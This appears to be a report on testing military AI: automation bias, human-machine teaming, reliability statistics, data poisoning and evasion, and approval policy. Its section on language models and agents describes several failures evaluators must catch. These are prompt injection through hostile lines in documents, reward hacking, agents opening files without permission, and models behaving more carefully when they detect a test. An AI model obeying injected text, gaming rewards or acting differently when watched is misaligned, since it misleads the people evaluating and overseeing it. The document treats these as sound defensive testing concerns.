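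Experienced professionals can do much worse when an AI gives them wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

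Advice can also influence decisions that have no agreed answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months and then choose how to balance soldiers' lives against civilians'. About 48% changed their choice after the adviser's recommendation, whether it came from a robot or a person. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended the opposite. The study can't show that any of them made a mistake, but human approval may be a weak safeguard if it shifts this easily.

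People don't always favour advice from a machine. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students tended to disagree with recommendations about cyber threats when they came from an AI. An evaluator therefore can't assume that operators will trust a component too much, or that they will trust it too little.

### Whether people and AI do better together

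Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

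The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, combining them with the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, the combination was 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In one experiment, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people managed 55%, and together they reached 69%. In identifying birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

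As components improve, a human check may start to reduce overall accuracy but still make the system safer. For example, an operator might reject many correct matches but reliably stop the few wrong ones that would cause a catastrophe. Evaluators therefore need to count dangerous errors separately.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that these experiments gave people little chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the analysis included feedback on whether answers were right, and a typical experiment had one session of 30 trials with no practice. When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, the person and AI together scored 0.30 above the better of the two working alone, but they scored 0.31 below it when people received explanations without feedback.

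The gain is uncertain, because its range of plausible values includes zero and none of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback. The idea is still sensible, since an explanation is hard to judge without learning whether the answer was right. Feedback may be scarce in military use. The robots' operator might never find out that a rejected person was the real recipient, so training has to supply that feedback.

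### Measuring cooperation from action logs

A team can score well even when its members cooperate poorly. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect this from a log of actions. The study paired 36 people with AI agents in a cooking game.

The method lists what must be true before each action and what the action changes. It then finds pairs of actions in which one player's action makes the other's possible, such as one player putting an onion on a counter and the other picking it up. An exchange counts as constructive only if the onion ends up in a finished soup and the players aren't just passing it back and forth.

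Teams with more constructive exchanges scored higher in a kitchen where neither player could finish a soup alone (a correlation of 0.81), but the correlation was only 0.19 in a second kitchen where cooperation was optional. In the second kitchen, the agents ignored between 70% and 98% of people's attempts to cooperate, depending on the type of agent. When the researchers paired agents with copies of themselves in that kitchen, two types earned the same score, although one averaged about ten constructive exchanges and the other fewer than two.

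The robots' logs could support a similar analysis. An evaluator could check whether operators opened the reference photograph before deciding, and whether their corrections changed what the robot did. But if the robot can't release its package without approval, every approval makes a delivery possible, so a count of cooperation would include approvals from operators who pressed the button without looking. Evaluators therefore also need to see what operators do when the robot is wrong.

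### Is human supervision nominal or effective?

Hawley has become pessimistic about human supervision. He calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation", and writes that with a poorly trained crew, such a system is in effect fully automatic. The radiologists' results support him, since they had the expertise to catch the errors but often missed them. If he is right, adding an approval button may do little to prevent errors, though it would give people someone to blame for them.

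More hopefully, many of these people may have had poor tools or preparation. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* attributes the problem to technical design and organisations as well as users, and a programme can change all three. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that such warnings reduce the bias people pick up from an AI. Hawley recommends training on difficult cases and teaching crews that the system can be wrong.

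The evidence so far suggests that design and training can improve supervision, but it doesn't show that they can make it reliable enough for a catastrophic hazard. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time. They had also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which probably made them harder to mislead. The robots' screen could likewise show the operator the camera image and require a decision before revealing the network's match. The extra step would take time, and operators might reject more correct matches.

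Much of the research also comes from settings unlike military use. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies, most done in laboratories, of people working with autonomous systems. A programme therefore needs results from its own operators and equipment.

### Designing the test

The test should compare the recogniser alone, operators alone and the two together on the same set of deliveries. The results for operators working alone show whether they can recognise the recipient. If operators and the recogniser together do no better than the recogniser alone, the human check isn't adding protection.

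Testers need to know the right answer for every delivery and to plant some wrong matches, using harmless packages. Most planted errors should be mistakes the recogniser has really made, since invented ones may be too obvious. Testers can tell operators that errors are possible, but not when they will occur.

The error rate should also be realistic, which makes the test long. As with trials of the component itself, showing a catch rate of at least 99% takes roughly 300 planted errors without a miss. Splitting these among forty operators, at eight errors each, would also keep a few unusually careful people from deciding the result. If the component errs in 10% of deliveries, each operator needs to check 80 deliveries. If it errs in 1%, each needs to check 800, which takes nearly seven hours at 30 seconds per delivery. Testers could add shorter sessions with many errors to learn which kinds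 people miss, but operators would probably be more alert in these sessions than in normal use.

Testers should give operators only as much time as they would have with the real robot, and should sometimes have both robots reach the handover at the same time. They should also delay the video, freeze it and cut the link. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing after the Patriot shootdowns called communications a "choke point" and said that some units lacked continuous access to the shared air picture. A test with perfect communications would not have reproduced that problem.

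The operators should be ordinary members of the units that will use the robots, with the usual training, and they should be tested at different points in a shift. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Navy experiment that is a useful model. Thirty-six trained service members searched real sonar images for artificial targets while staying awake for more than 24 hours. An imperfect program highlighted possible targets in three of the four sessions.

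The operators' accuracy held steady as they grew tired, but their confidence predicted less reliably whether they were right. Their trust in the program also fell, although its behaviour hadn't changed. They worked without the program only in one session, when they were alert, so the study can't show how much the program protected them from fatigue. Evaluators could measure this by testing tired operators both with and without the component.

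### What to measure

No single measure is enough, because each can look good for the wrong reason:

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Share of wrong outputs caught | An operator who rejects everything scores 100% |
| Share of correct outputs rejected | An operator who approves everything scores a perfect zero |
| Agreement with the component | High agreement may mean that the component is accurate or that the operator isn't checking |
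| Response time | A fast answer may come from skill or carelessness, and a good average can hide answers that come too late |
| Workload ratings | Operators who have stopped checking may find the job easy |
| Trust ratings | High trust is good only if the component deserves it, and people may not act as they say they feel |
| Confidence in decisions | Tired operators may be sure of wrong answers |
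| Mission score | Easy conditions or one hard-working partner can produce a high score |
| Constructive exchanges in the log | Approvals given without looking count too |

Evaluators should report the first two measures together for each condition, since an operator can easily improve one at the expense of the other.

### When the evaluator can rely on the operator

The evaluator can find the largest share of errors that the operator may miss in each condition by dividing the highest acceptable rate of wrong deliveries by the component's error rate in that condition. If the limit is 0.1% and the component errs in 5% of deliveries in clear weather, the operator may miss one error in 50. In fog, where the component errs in 30% of deliveries, the operator may miss only one in 300.

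The test has to show that typical operators meet this standard, with enough planted errors to rule out luck. It also has to show that they don't reject so many correct matches that the unit would stop using the robots or tell operators to be less careful. To prove the fog figure, operators would have to catch about 900 planted errors without a miss. Forbidding deliveries in fog or relying on the radio tag would probably be cheaper.

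If operators fail the test, the programme can improve the screen or the training and test them again. Until they pass, the evaluator should not count them as a safeguard and should rate the function as if it acted without supervision.

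## Testing the machine-learning component and the system around it

Tests of supervision show how many errors operators catch. Evaluators also need to know how often the ML component errs, in which conditions, and what the rest of the system does with its mistakes. They usually gather this evidence in four stages, each of which can reveal faults that the stages before it would miss:

| Stage | Who usually does it | What they test | Example of a fault |
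|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Developer, with checks by government developmental testers | Labels, sources and coverage | The training set has no photographs of the recipient in a hood |
| Model alone | Developer, then developmental testers with images the developer hasn't seen | Error rates and sensitivity to small changes | The network has learned to recognise the recipient's red scarf |
| Model in the system | Contractor and developmental testers | Cameras, processors, timing and other software | The network's answer arrives after the robot has moved on |
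| System with operators | Independent operational testers and ordinary military units | Complete missions in realistic conditions | Units send the robots out at dusk, which nobody had expected |

A failure at one stage often sends the work back to an earlier one. If the robots miss the recipient during a rainy field trial, the developer may have to collect images taken in the rain, retrain the network and repeat the model tests.

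### The guidance behind the sequence

The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing of AI follows a similar order. Testers check the data, then the model, then the system with the model in it, and they track performance after fielding. The department's companion *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers machines that act physically on their own, such as the delivery robots, but not aids that only advise an operator, such as a launcher finder. It warns that removing continuous human control shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

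Both guidebooks are advice, while DoD Manual 5000.101, on operational testing of AI, sets requirements. The manual appears to be still in force, since the Department of War's July 2026 list shows no amendment, but it may be revised. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the department's test policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test repeatedly during development and keep asking users for feedback. It found little of this in the policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending. As of March 2026, officials planned to revise the department-wide test policies by the end of the year. It isn't clear whether the revision will include this manual, so a programme should check for a new version before writing its test plan.

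### Examining the data

The developmental testing guidebook divides checks on data into verification and validation. In verification, testers check that the labels are correct, that the data are in a consistent format and that nobody has tampered with them. In validation, they check that the data suit the mission. Correctly labelled photographs taken in summer could pass verification but fail validation for robots that must work in snow.

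Testers can start by checking the test set for wrong labels. They have two people label a random sample of the images without seeing the developer's labels. If 2% of the labels in the test set are wrong, even a perfect network will seem to err about 2% of the time, so testers can't confirm an error rate below 1% until someone corrects the labels.

Next, testers can count the images for each kind of weather, light and clothing, and search for near copies across the training and test sets. The counts may help them spot "giraffing", the guidebook's term for a model that reports giraffes where there are none because too many of its training pictures contained them. If the recipient appears in nearly every training image, the robots' network may learn to find a recipient in any crowd, even when there is none.

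Developers can also introduce problems when they prepare the data. They usually remove errors, put values on a common scale and fill gaps. But discarding blurred photographs as errors may remove the best examples of what a walking robot's camera records in the rain. The guidebook therefore advises testers to learn how the developer cleaned, transformed and divided the data.

The manual makes the programme manager responsible for giving operational testers access to the training data. The manager also works with the testers to appoint a trusted agent, who helps build and maintain the test sets. The independent set should grow over time to cover more of the conditions in which units will use the system. The department's policy requires verification and validation of data, but as of February 2025 the department had issued no official guidance on how to comply.

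### Corrupted inputs and training-data sources

Even a model trained on good data can fail if a fault changes the data it receives in use. Nagy and Sivapragasam address this in a subsystem hazard analysis, which looks for hazards within one part of a system and at its connections with other parts. Their example is the mission planner's naive Bayes classifier, which uses 17 attributes to sort missions into five classes, one for each statistical model.

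Suppose one attribute is visibility, and its sensor fails. If the message leaves the value blank, the classifier can ignore it and use the other 16. But faulty software might replace the blank with a zero, which the classifier would treat as dense fog. Suppose the other attributes have ruled out three of the five classes and favour the clear-weather class over the fog class by 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. If zero visibility is 20 times as likely in the fog class as in the clear-weather class, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of fog. The classifier then chooses the wrong class with 80% confidence, although its arithmetic is correct.

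Nagy and Sivapragasam's questions about corrupted inputs, six in all, might have these answers for the false zero:

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Does the corruption create variations that the model needs training on? | Yes, if the planner must keep working when the visibility sensor fails |
| Does it make the training data more complex or change their sources? | Perhaps, since a weather forecast could replace the missing reading |
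| Will the developer consider it when choosing an algorithm? | It is relevant, because naive Bayes can skip a blank but logistic regression usually needs a substitute value |
| Does the model need many more examples? | Probably, because visibility could fail in many different situations |
| Can the developer find or create enough of them? | Yes, by overwriting real readings with zeros |
| Will they resemble the corruption that occurs in use? | Only if engineers know how the sensor fails, since it might freeze at its last reading instead |

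The first question needs only a yes or no, but most of the others need an explanation. Testers should also simulate faults by sending the planner false zeros, frozen readings and late messages. Conventional code is sometimes a better remedy than more training. For example, a few lines could reject a visibility reading whenever the sensor reports a fault.

Training on every possible fault would also be impractical. If each of the 17 attributes can be present or missing, there are 2^17, or 131,072, patterns. A training set of 15,000 samples, the number that Nagy and Sivapragasam used for other algorithms in the planner, could include at most about 11% of them.

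Nagy and Sivapragasam also ask how the training data reach the developer. They distinguish three arrangements, each of which gives testers something different to check:

- Several sources each supply one or more attributes. The sources may not line up in time, so a traffic count from noon could end up next to a weather reading from midnight.
- One source supplies all of the attributes together. Timing is easier to control, but a single wrong assumption in a simulator could affect every attribute.
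- Some attributes arrive together and others separately. Two sources may then supply the same attribute with different values, and testers need to know which one the software uses.

Training inputs should always match those the model will receive in use. If the developer trained the classifier on one tidy file but the fielded planner collects the classifier's input attributes from separate messages, the classifier may not have learned to handle a late message.

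### What 90% accuracy means

Once the data are ready, testers run the model alone on images it hasn't seen. They often summarise the results as accuracy, the share of images the model classified correctly. This figure is easy to misread because it doesn't show how often the model makes a particular mistake. A model that identifies launchers with 90% accuracy got 10% of the test images wrong, but its chance of mistaking a hospital for a launcher may be higher or lower than 10%.

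Imagine that the aircraft photographs 1,000 objects, ten of which are launchers. The model has a sensitivity of 90%, so it reports 90% of the launchers. It also has a specificity of 90%, so it correctly dismisses 90% of everything else:

| | Launcher reported | No launcher reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other objects | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

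The model classifies 900 of the 1,000 objects correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. But only 9 of its 108 alarms are correct, so its precision is about 8%.

None of these figures gives the chance that the model reports a hospital as a launcher. If five of the objects are hospitals and the model errs on them as often as on other objects, about one alarm in 216 will be for a hospital. If the model mistakes hospitals for launchers 60% of the time because of their towers, about one alarm in 36 will be for a hospital. The model's overall accuracy could be 90% in both cases. Testers therefore need enough pictures of hospitals to measure the error rate on hospitals separately. Whether a weapon then hits the hospital depends on the operator and the rest of the system.

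Precision also depends on how common launchers are in the test set. With 500 launchers and 500 other objects, the same model would raise 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, for a precision of 90%. A unit that relied on that figure would expect too many of its alarms in the field to be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct in the original example, specificity would have to rise to about 99.1%.

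The developer's choice of what to reward during training affects these figures. The developmental testing guidebook describes a hypothetical detector of chemical attacks whose developer has an incentive to miss as few attacks as possible. The developer therefore penalises missed attacks so heavily in training that the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable. Testers can look for this problem by asking developers what they trained the model to optimise. Developers can also train several experimental versions with different penalties, so that the military can see the trade-offs before choosing one.

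Metamorphic tests check one small change at a time, such as slightly darkening an image. Mathematical proofs can cover all small changes of a certain kind, but mostly for small networks. According to the guidebook, a tool called Neurify verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. A proof about small changes in pixel brightness also does not cover what happens when the recipient changes coats.

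### How many successful trials are enough?

To show that a component is reliable, testers can run it a set number of times and require that it never fail. They can calculate that number from the reliability they want to show.

Let R be the probability of success in one trial. If the trials are independent, the component succeeds in all n of them with probability R^n. Testers want an inadequate component to have little chance of doing this. For a confidence level C, they require:

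R^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since ln(R) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Rounding up to a whole number gives these test sizes at 95% confidence:

| Reliability to show | ln(0.05) / ln(R) | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28.4 | 29 |
| 99% | 298.1 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,994.2 | 2,995 |

Reducing the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten requires about ten times as many trials. Testers can allow for a failure if they plan for it in advance. For example, 473 trials with no more than one failure support the same claim of 99% reliability as 299 with none.

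The 95% means that a component with less than the required reliability would pass the test no more than 5% of the time. The probability that a passing component meets the requirement also depends on how reliable such components usually are, so it need not be 95%.

The test also rejects many good components. One with 99.9% reliability, which fails a tenth as often as a 99% standard allows, would still fail the 299-trial test about a quarter of the time. This tempts developers to make a small change and try again. An inadequate component will eventually pass by luck given enough attempts, so testers should report every attempt and use new test images each time.

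#### When the trials are not independent or representative

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict the result of another. Military tests often break this assumption because flights are expensive and each flight produces many images. Suppose testers collect 300 images on ten flights, with 30 of the same launcher on each. If the model either recognises that launcher in all 30 images or misses it in all of them, the test effectively has only ten trials. Ten successes show a reliability of at least 74% at 95% confidence, compared with at least 99% for 300 independent successes. The effective number of trials is usually between ten and 300, and testers can estimate it from how much the results vary between flights.

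The trials also have to represent real use. If 30 of 299 successful trials took place in fog, only those 30 show how the system performs in fog, and they are enough to show a reliability of about 90%. A unit that often operates in fog should not rely on the 99% figure from all 299 trials.

An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions. A net that hides a launcher from the model might be rare in the test set, but once the enemy learns that it works, every launcher may have one. Random trials run before the war can't rule this out, however many there are. Evaluators should therefore state which conditions a reliability figure covers and treat deliberate deception as a separate problem.

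### Choosing the test conditions

Testers first have to list the conditions that could affect the result. For the recipient recogniser, these might be light, weather, crowding and clothing. With only three levels of each, there are 81 combinations. Combinatorial testing, one of the manual's listed methods, reduces the number of tests by covering every pair of levels rather than every full combination. In this example, nine well-chosen tests are enough. They would include dusk with rain and rain with a hood, but could miss a failure that occurs only when dusk, rain and a hood occur together. One success in each combination tested is also weak evidence, because a model that fails half the time under those conditions could easily pass a single test.

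Testers can estimate average performance by drawing cases at random, in proportion to how often they expect each condition to occur. This gives few cases in rare conditions, so they also need to search for the worst results. The guidebook describes sequential testing, in which the result of each test determines the next. If the network barely recognises the recipient at 40 degrees from the front, the testers might try 45 degrees, then add rain. They can also concentrate on conditions with few training examples, where errors are more likely.

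Random and adversarial tests measure different things, so testers shouldn't combine their results. Ten failures in 100 deliberately difficult cases don't show that the system will fail 10% of the time in use. But it would still be unsafe to ignore those ten failures because the system succeeded in 300 random cases, especially if an enemy could reproduce them.

The manual suggests judging whether test data are adequate by how much they differ from the training data, which helps to show whether the model can generalise, and by how closely they match the operational environment. Testers need both measures because photographs from a ski resort, for example, may differ greatly from the training data but be irrelevant to a desert mission.

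### Synthetic data and simulation

Simulation lets testers try thousands of cases that would be too dangerous, rare or expensive to stage. They can put a simulated child in front of a simulated robot and repeat the scene at different walking speeds. The main problem is that a neural network may respond to details that people don't notice and the simulation leaves out.

The recipient recogniser is especially vulnerable because most of its training images are synthetic. If the program that generates them draws people with slightly sharper edges than a camera records, the network may learn to rely on those edges. Test images from the same program would have the same flaw, so the network could score well on them and then fail on the street.

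Testers can look for differences between real and synthetic images in two ways. Principal component analysis finds the main ways a set of images varies, and a large difference between the real and synthetic sets suggests a problem. Explanation tools can then show whether the network relies on the same features in both. Neither method can prove that the images match in every way that affects the network, so testers still need real images.

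They should also report the results for real and synthetic images separately. If the network is right on 95% of synthetic images and 80% of real ones, a test set that is 90% synthetic gives an average of 93.5%, which hides most of the shortfall on real images. The manual allows synthetic images in the independent test set but requires the test plan to clearly identify which data are real and which are synthetic.

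Simulating the whole robot is harder because the simulation has to get the timing right as well as the images. According to the guidebook, the most faithful simulations run the system's actual software in real time. A simulation that delivers every camera image on schedule won't show what happens when a hot processor drops half of them. Detailed simulations are slow, so testers might try thousands of cases in a simple simulation, rerun the worst in a detailed one, and then stage some of those with a real robot.

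The staged cases should include some where the simulation predicts success and some where it predicts failure. If testers check only the predicted failures, they can't discover the failures that the simulation missed. Even when the live results match the simulation well, they support it only near the conditions tested. The guidebook warns that no statistical method can validate a simulation across regions that have no live data and where behaviour may change abruptly.

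### Testing the model inside the system

The guidebook advises testers to finish testing the component alone and make sure the rest of the system is stable before combining the two. They should then add parts a few at a time. If they connect the camera, network, motors and radio all at once and the robot walks past the recipient, they will have trouble finding the cause.

Many faults appear only on the real equipment. Dirt on the lens or a new camera mount could change the images. A network that takes 0.05 seconds to process an image on the developer's computer might take 0.4 seconds on the robot's processor. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot would walk 60 centimetres between taking a picture and getting the result. The manual therefore requires testers to consider the effects of compressing a model or converting it for another kind of processor.

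When a system has several models, testers need to check each model and their combined results. The robots' recognition and motion networks could each meet their requirements but still cause a bad handover if the recognition signal flickers. Testers can find this problem by replaying a flickering signal before they risk a handover with a person.

For systems with run-time assurance, the guidebook adds checks of the monitor, the backup and the switch between controllers in both directions. Evaluators learn little about these parts from a test in which nothing goes wrong, so testers have to create faults, for example by covering the robot's camera as it approaches an obstacle.

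A published US Air Force flight test of Guardrails on a modified F-16 included 14 successful scenarios. If the scenarios had been random and independent, which they weren't, they would show only that reliability was at least 81%, at 95% confidence. Because the pilot was trying to cause failures, the flights are stronger evidence about the manoeuvres tested than this calculation suggests, but they didn't test other manoeuvres.

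### Testing under attack

The manual requires tests of a system's ability to survive attack to include four techniques aimed at AI:

- Data poisoning changes the data used to build or test a model. An insider might add photographs of strangers with a certain badge and label them all as the recipient.
- Evasion deceives a working model. A thief might wear the recipient's usual coat or a pattern that confuses the network.
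- Interrogation means querying a model to learn about it. An enemy with a captured robot could show it hundreds of faces and see which ones it accepts.
- Extraction retrieves information using AI techniques, such as details of the recipient's appearance from the captured network.

Ordinary test images are unlikely to reveal a poisoned model. The network could recognise people correctly in all 299 trials and still accept anyone wearing the badge, because nobody in the test wore one. Testers have to trace where the training images came from, look for unusual groups among them and test how the finished model responds to suspicious features.

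The result of an evasion test depends on how much the attacker knows. Testers might give one team only a public description of the robots, let another query the network, and give a third a complete copy of it. If only the third team succeeds, protecting the model from theft may be much of the solution. If the first team succeeds with a borrowed coat, secrecy won't help much. The teams should also test their attacks on a real robot, because a pattern that fools the network in an image file may stop working when the cloth folds or the light changes.

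A finding that an attack failed is weak evidence unless evaluators report how long the attackers had, what they knew and how skilled they were. The finding also goes out of date as attackers improve.

Attackers can also target the software and networks around a model. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual in effect since 25 February 2026, sets procedures for developmental cyber security testing. An evaluator would need to coordinate these tests with those of the model, because an intruder who can replace the model's parameter file can change its behaviour without altering what the camera sees.

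### Testing complete missions

In the last stage, operational testers watch an ordinary unit carry out complete missions. The manual directs testers to assess whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves the conditions in which it should work well. They also assess whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. The guidebook warns against testing with engineers, contractors or specially prepared "golden" crews, who may compensate for a poor screen or poor training without noticing.

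Part of the test should be unscripted, to reveal cases that nobody would have written into a laboratory test. Soldiers might discover that the robots walk faster when they follow a truck, and start using them that way. The people playing thieves might learn that two of them can stop a robot by standing close together. The guidebook recommends setting aside resources for this free play and following up on any surprising behaviour.

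Operational tests usually have too few missions to prove high reliability, but they can show that an earlier estimate was wrong. If model tests predicted a 95% success rate and the robots succeed in only 12 of 20 missions, bad luck is extremely unlikely to explain the gap. Testers can then use the logs to find out what differed, which may be the images, the equipment or the way the unit used the robots.

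A test can be realistic in some respects and controlled in others. In the US Navy's experiment on tired sonar operators, researchers put artificial targets into real sonar images so they knew the right answers. Operational testers who use a similar method should check whether the artificial targets are easier or harder to see than real ones. A follow-up at sea, with a few real objects in known positions, could show whether the results hold there.

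### Language models, agents and other learning systems

The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, but the military already uses generative AI in operations. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System. They treat Operation Epic Fury as proof that AI is now central to American warfighting. Evaluators of such systems can keep the four stages but have to change what they measure.

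A general-purpose language model has too much training data to inspect item by item, and the vendor may not share it. At the data stage, testers therefore concentrate on the test questions and any military documents the model can consult. They should write new questions, because published ones and their answers may be in the training data.

When a task has no single right answer, testers need rules for grading. For a summary of an intelligence report, they might list the facts that must appear and have two analysts mark any statement that the report doesn't support. They should count dangerous errors, such as a wrong location, separately from clumsy writing. A second language model can grade far more summaries than people can, but testers have to compare its grades with the analysts' on a sample, because both models could easily miss the same error.

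The same request can also produce different answers each time. If a model invents a place name in one answer out of 20, a single test will miss the problem 95% of the time. Testers would need to repeat the request 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once, using the earlier formula (ln(0.05) / ln(0.95), rounded up). They should also reword the request, since soldiers won't all phrase it the same way.

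Testers should count each complete task an agent attempts as one trial. If a task takes 20 steps and the agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it will get all 20 right in about 82% of tasks. The figure could be higher if the agent notices and corrects its errors, or lower if an early mistake leads to errors in later steps. Testers also need to record what the agent did during the task, because it might deliver the right supplies after reading files it had no permission to open.

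For a realistic test, testers give the agent copies of the tools and networks it will use, and they have to confirm that nothing in the copies connects to live systems. Some of the documents the agent reads during the test should contain hostile instructions, such as a line in an enemy message telling it to send its files elsewhere. The agent should treat that line as information and carry on with its task.

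Systems that learn by trial and error can also find ways to earn a reward without doing the job. The guidebook calls this reward hacking and describes detecting it as a key task for developmental testers. For example, if the robots' synchronising network were rewarded only for a small gap between arrival times, it might learn to make both robots walk so slowly that neither arrived. There would then be no gap, and testers who measured only the reward would see a perfect score.

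Some language models can detect that they are being tested, perhaps from an invented place name or a scenario that is too neat. A model that behaves more carefully when it detects a test will look safer than it is in use. The test-size calculation is then invalid because it assumes that the trials represent real missions, and running more of the same trials doesn't help.

Testers can make the trials harder to recognise as tests by building them from real requests and realistic files. They can also run each task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and compare the model's behaviour. If it behaves worse without the signs, the original results were probably too favourable. Similar behaviour in both versions gives testers some reassurance, but the model may have recognised both as tests.

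## Approving the system, monitoring it and evaluating changes

When testing ends, an official has to decide whether units can use the system. Few test results settle this directly. If the recipient recogniser erred in 2% of trials, the official can't tell from that figure alone how often a package will reach a stranger, or whether the error rate will be the same in the rain.

### From test results to an argument

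An assurance argument links each claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers call it a safety case when the main claim is about safety, and British defence standards have long required contractors to write one.

The main claim has to be precise enough to be wrong. For the design in which an operator approves each handover, it might be that no more than one delivery in 1,000 goes to the wrong person in dry weather, with version 7 of the network. Three narrower claims could support it:

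| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser picks the wrong person in no more than 2% of deliveries | Trials on images the developer hasn't seen, then with the real camera | Units often work in conditions that were rare in the trials |
| The operator misses no more than one in 20 of these errors | Tests of ordinary operators with planted errors | The planted errors were easier to spot than real ones |
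| The package stays locked until the operator approves | Analysis of the lock's code, and tests with the radio link cut | A later update lets the robot skip the approval |

Multiplying 2% by one in 20 gives 0.1%, or one delivery in 1,000. If evaluators have shown each of these two limits at 95% confidence, their confidence that both hold may be only 90%, because either could be wrong. Laying out the argument like this makes such weaknesses easier to find. But whoever writes the argument will tend to look for supporting evidence, so someone else should try to refute each claim.

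The official also needs a list of the remaining risks, including those nobody has measured, such as a thief in a good disguise. The approval should set conditions of use, and units have to be able to tell when these no longer hold. For example, an operator can check that the weather is dry, but not that the camera images resemble the training data.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

The evaluator estimates how often the system is likely to fail and how certain that estimate is. Whether the mission justifies the risk is a decision for someone responsible for both the mission and the harm. Two officials could reasonably reach different decisions from the same finding if one unit needs the robots to deliver an antidote and the other could send a truck instead.

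Under Department of Defense engineering policy, the service's acquisition executive accepts high risks, the executive in charge of a group of programmes accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts the rest. Under the optional ratings in MIL-STD-882E, a wrong match was a serious risk in the veto design but a medium one in the approval design. Lowering the rating by adding safeguards therefore passes the decision to accept the risk down to the programme manager, who is under the most pressure to deliver on time. That is reasonable if the safeguards work, so evaluators should test them before anyone uses them to lower the rating.

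The signed record should list the evaluator's findings separately from the official's decision to accept the risk, and it should include a description of what evidence was missing. An evaluator who softens a finding because a unit badly needs the system has in effect accepted the risk without the authority to do so. Officials also misreport the finding if they accept a risk and then call the system "proven safe".

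### What Directive 3000.09 adds for autonomous weapons

Some weapons need a further review under Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Such a weapon is autonomous even if an operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

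The delivery robots are unarmed, so the directive doesn't cover them. If the launcher-hunting aircraft carried a weapon, it would be semi-autonomous when an operator selected each launcher. It would become autonomous if the operator authorised attacks on "missile launchers in this valley" and left the aircraft to find them, because the directive doesn't count a type of target as a specific group.

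Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before fielding, they have to verify, among other things, that:

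- commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
- testers assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- a monitoring regime will pick up changes in the environment, the input data and the way units use the weapon;
- lawyers have completed their review.

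"Appropriate" human judgement does not require a person to approve every shot. The directive calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate, so evaluators have to get one from somebody else.

Weapons exempt from the senior review, though not from testing, include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by targeting equipment. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably be exempt, even though Patriots killed two friendly aircrews in 2003. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The department has revealed little about how it applies the reviews to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026),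 so outsiders can't easily judge how strict the reviews are.

The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The update was due in early September, but no new version appears to have been published, so the January 2023 text is still the one to use.

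### Accountability under Britain's JSP 936

Britain's Ministry of Defence assigns accountability for AI by organisation. Its JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), covers the ministry's AI generally, armed or not, so it would apply to the delivery robots. Each main part of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for whether its AI follows the ministry's ethical principles.

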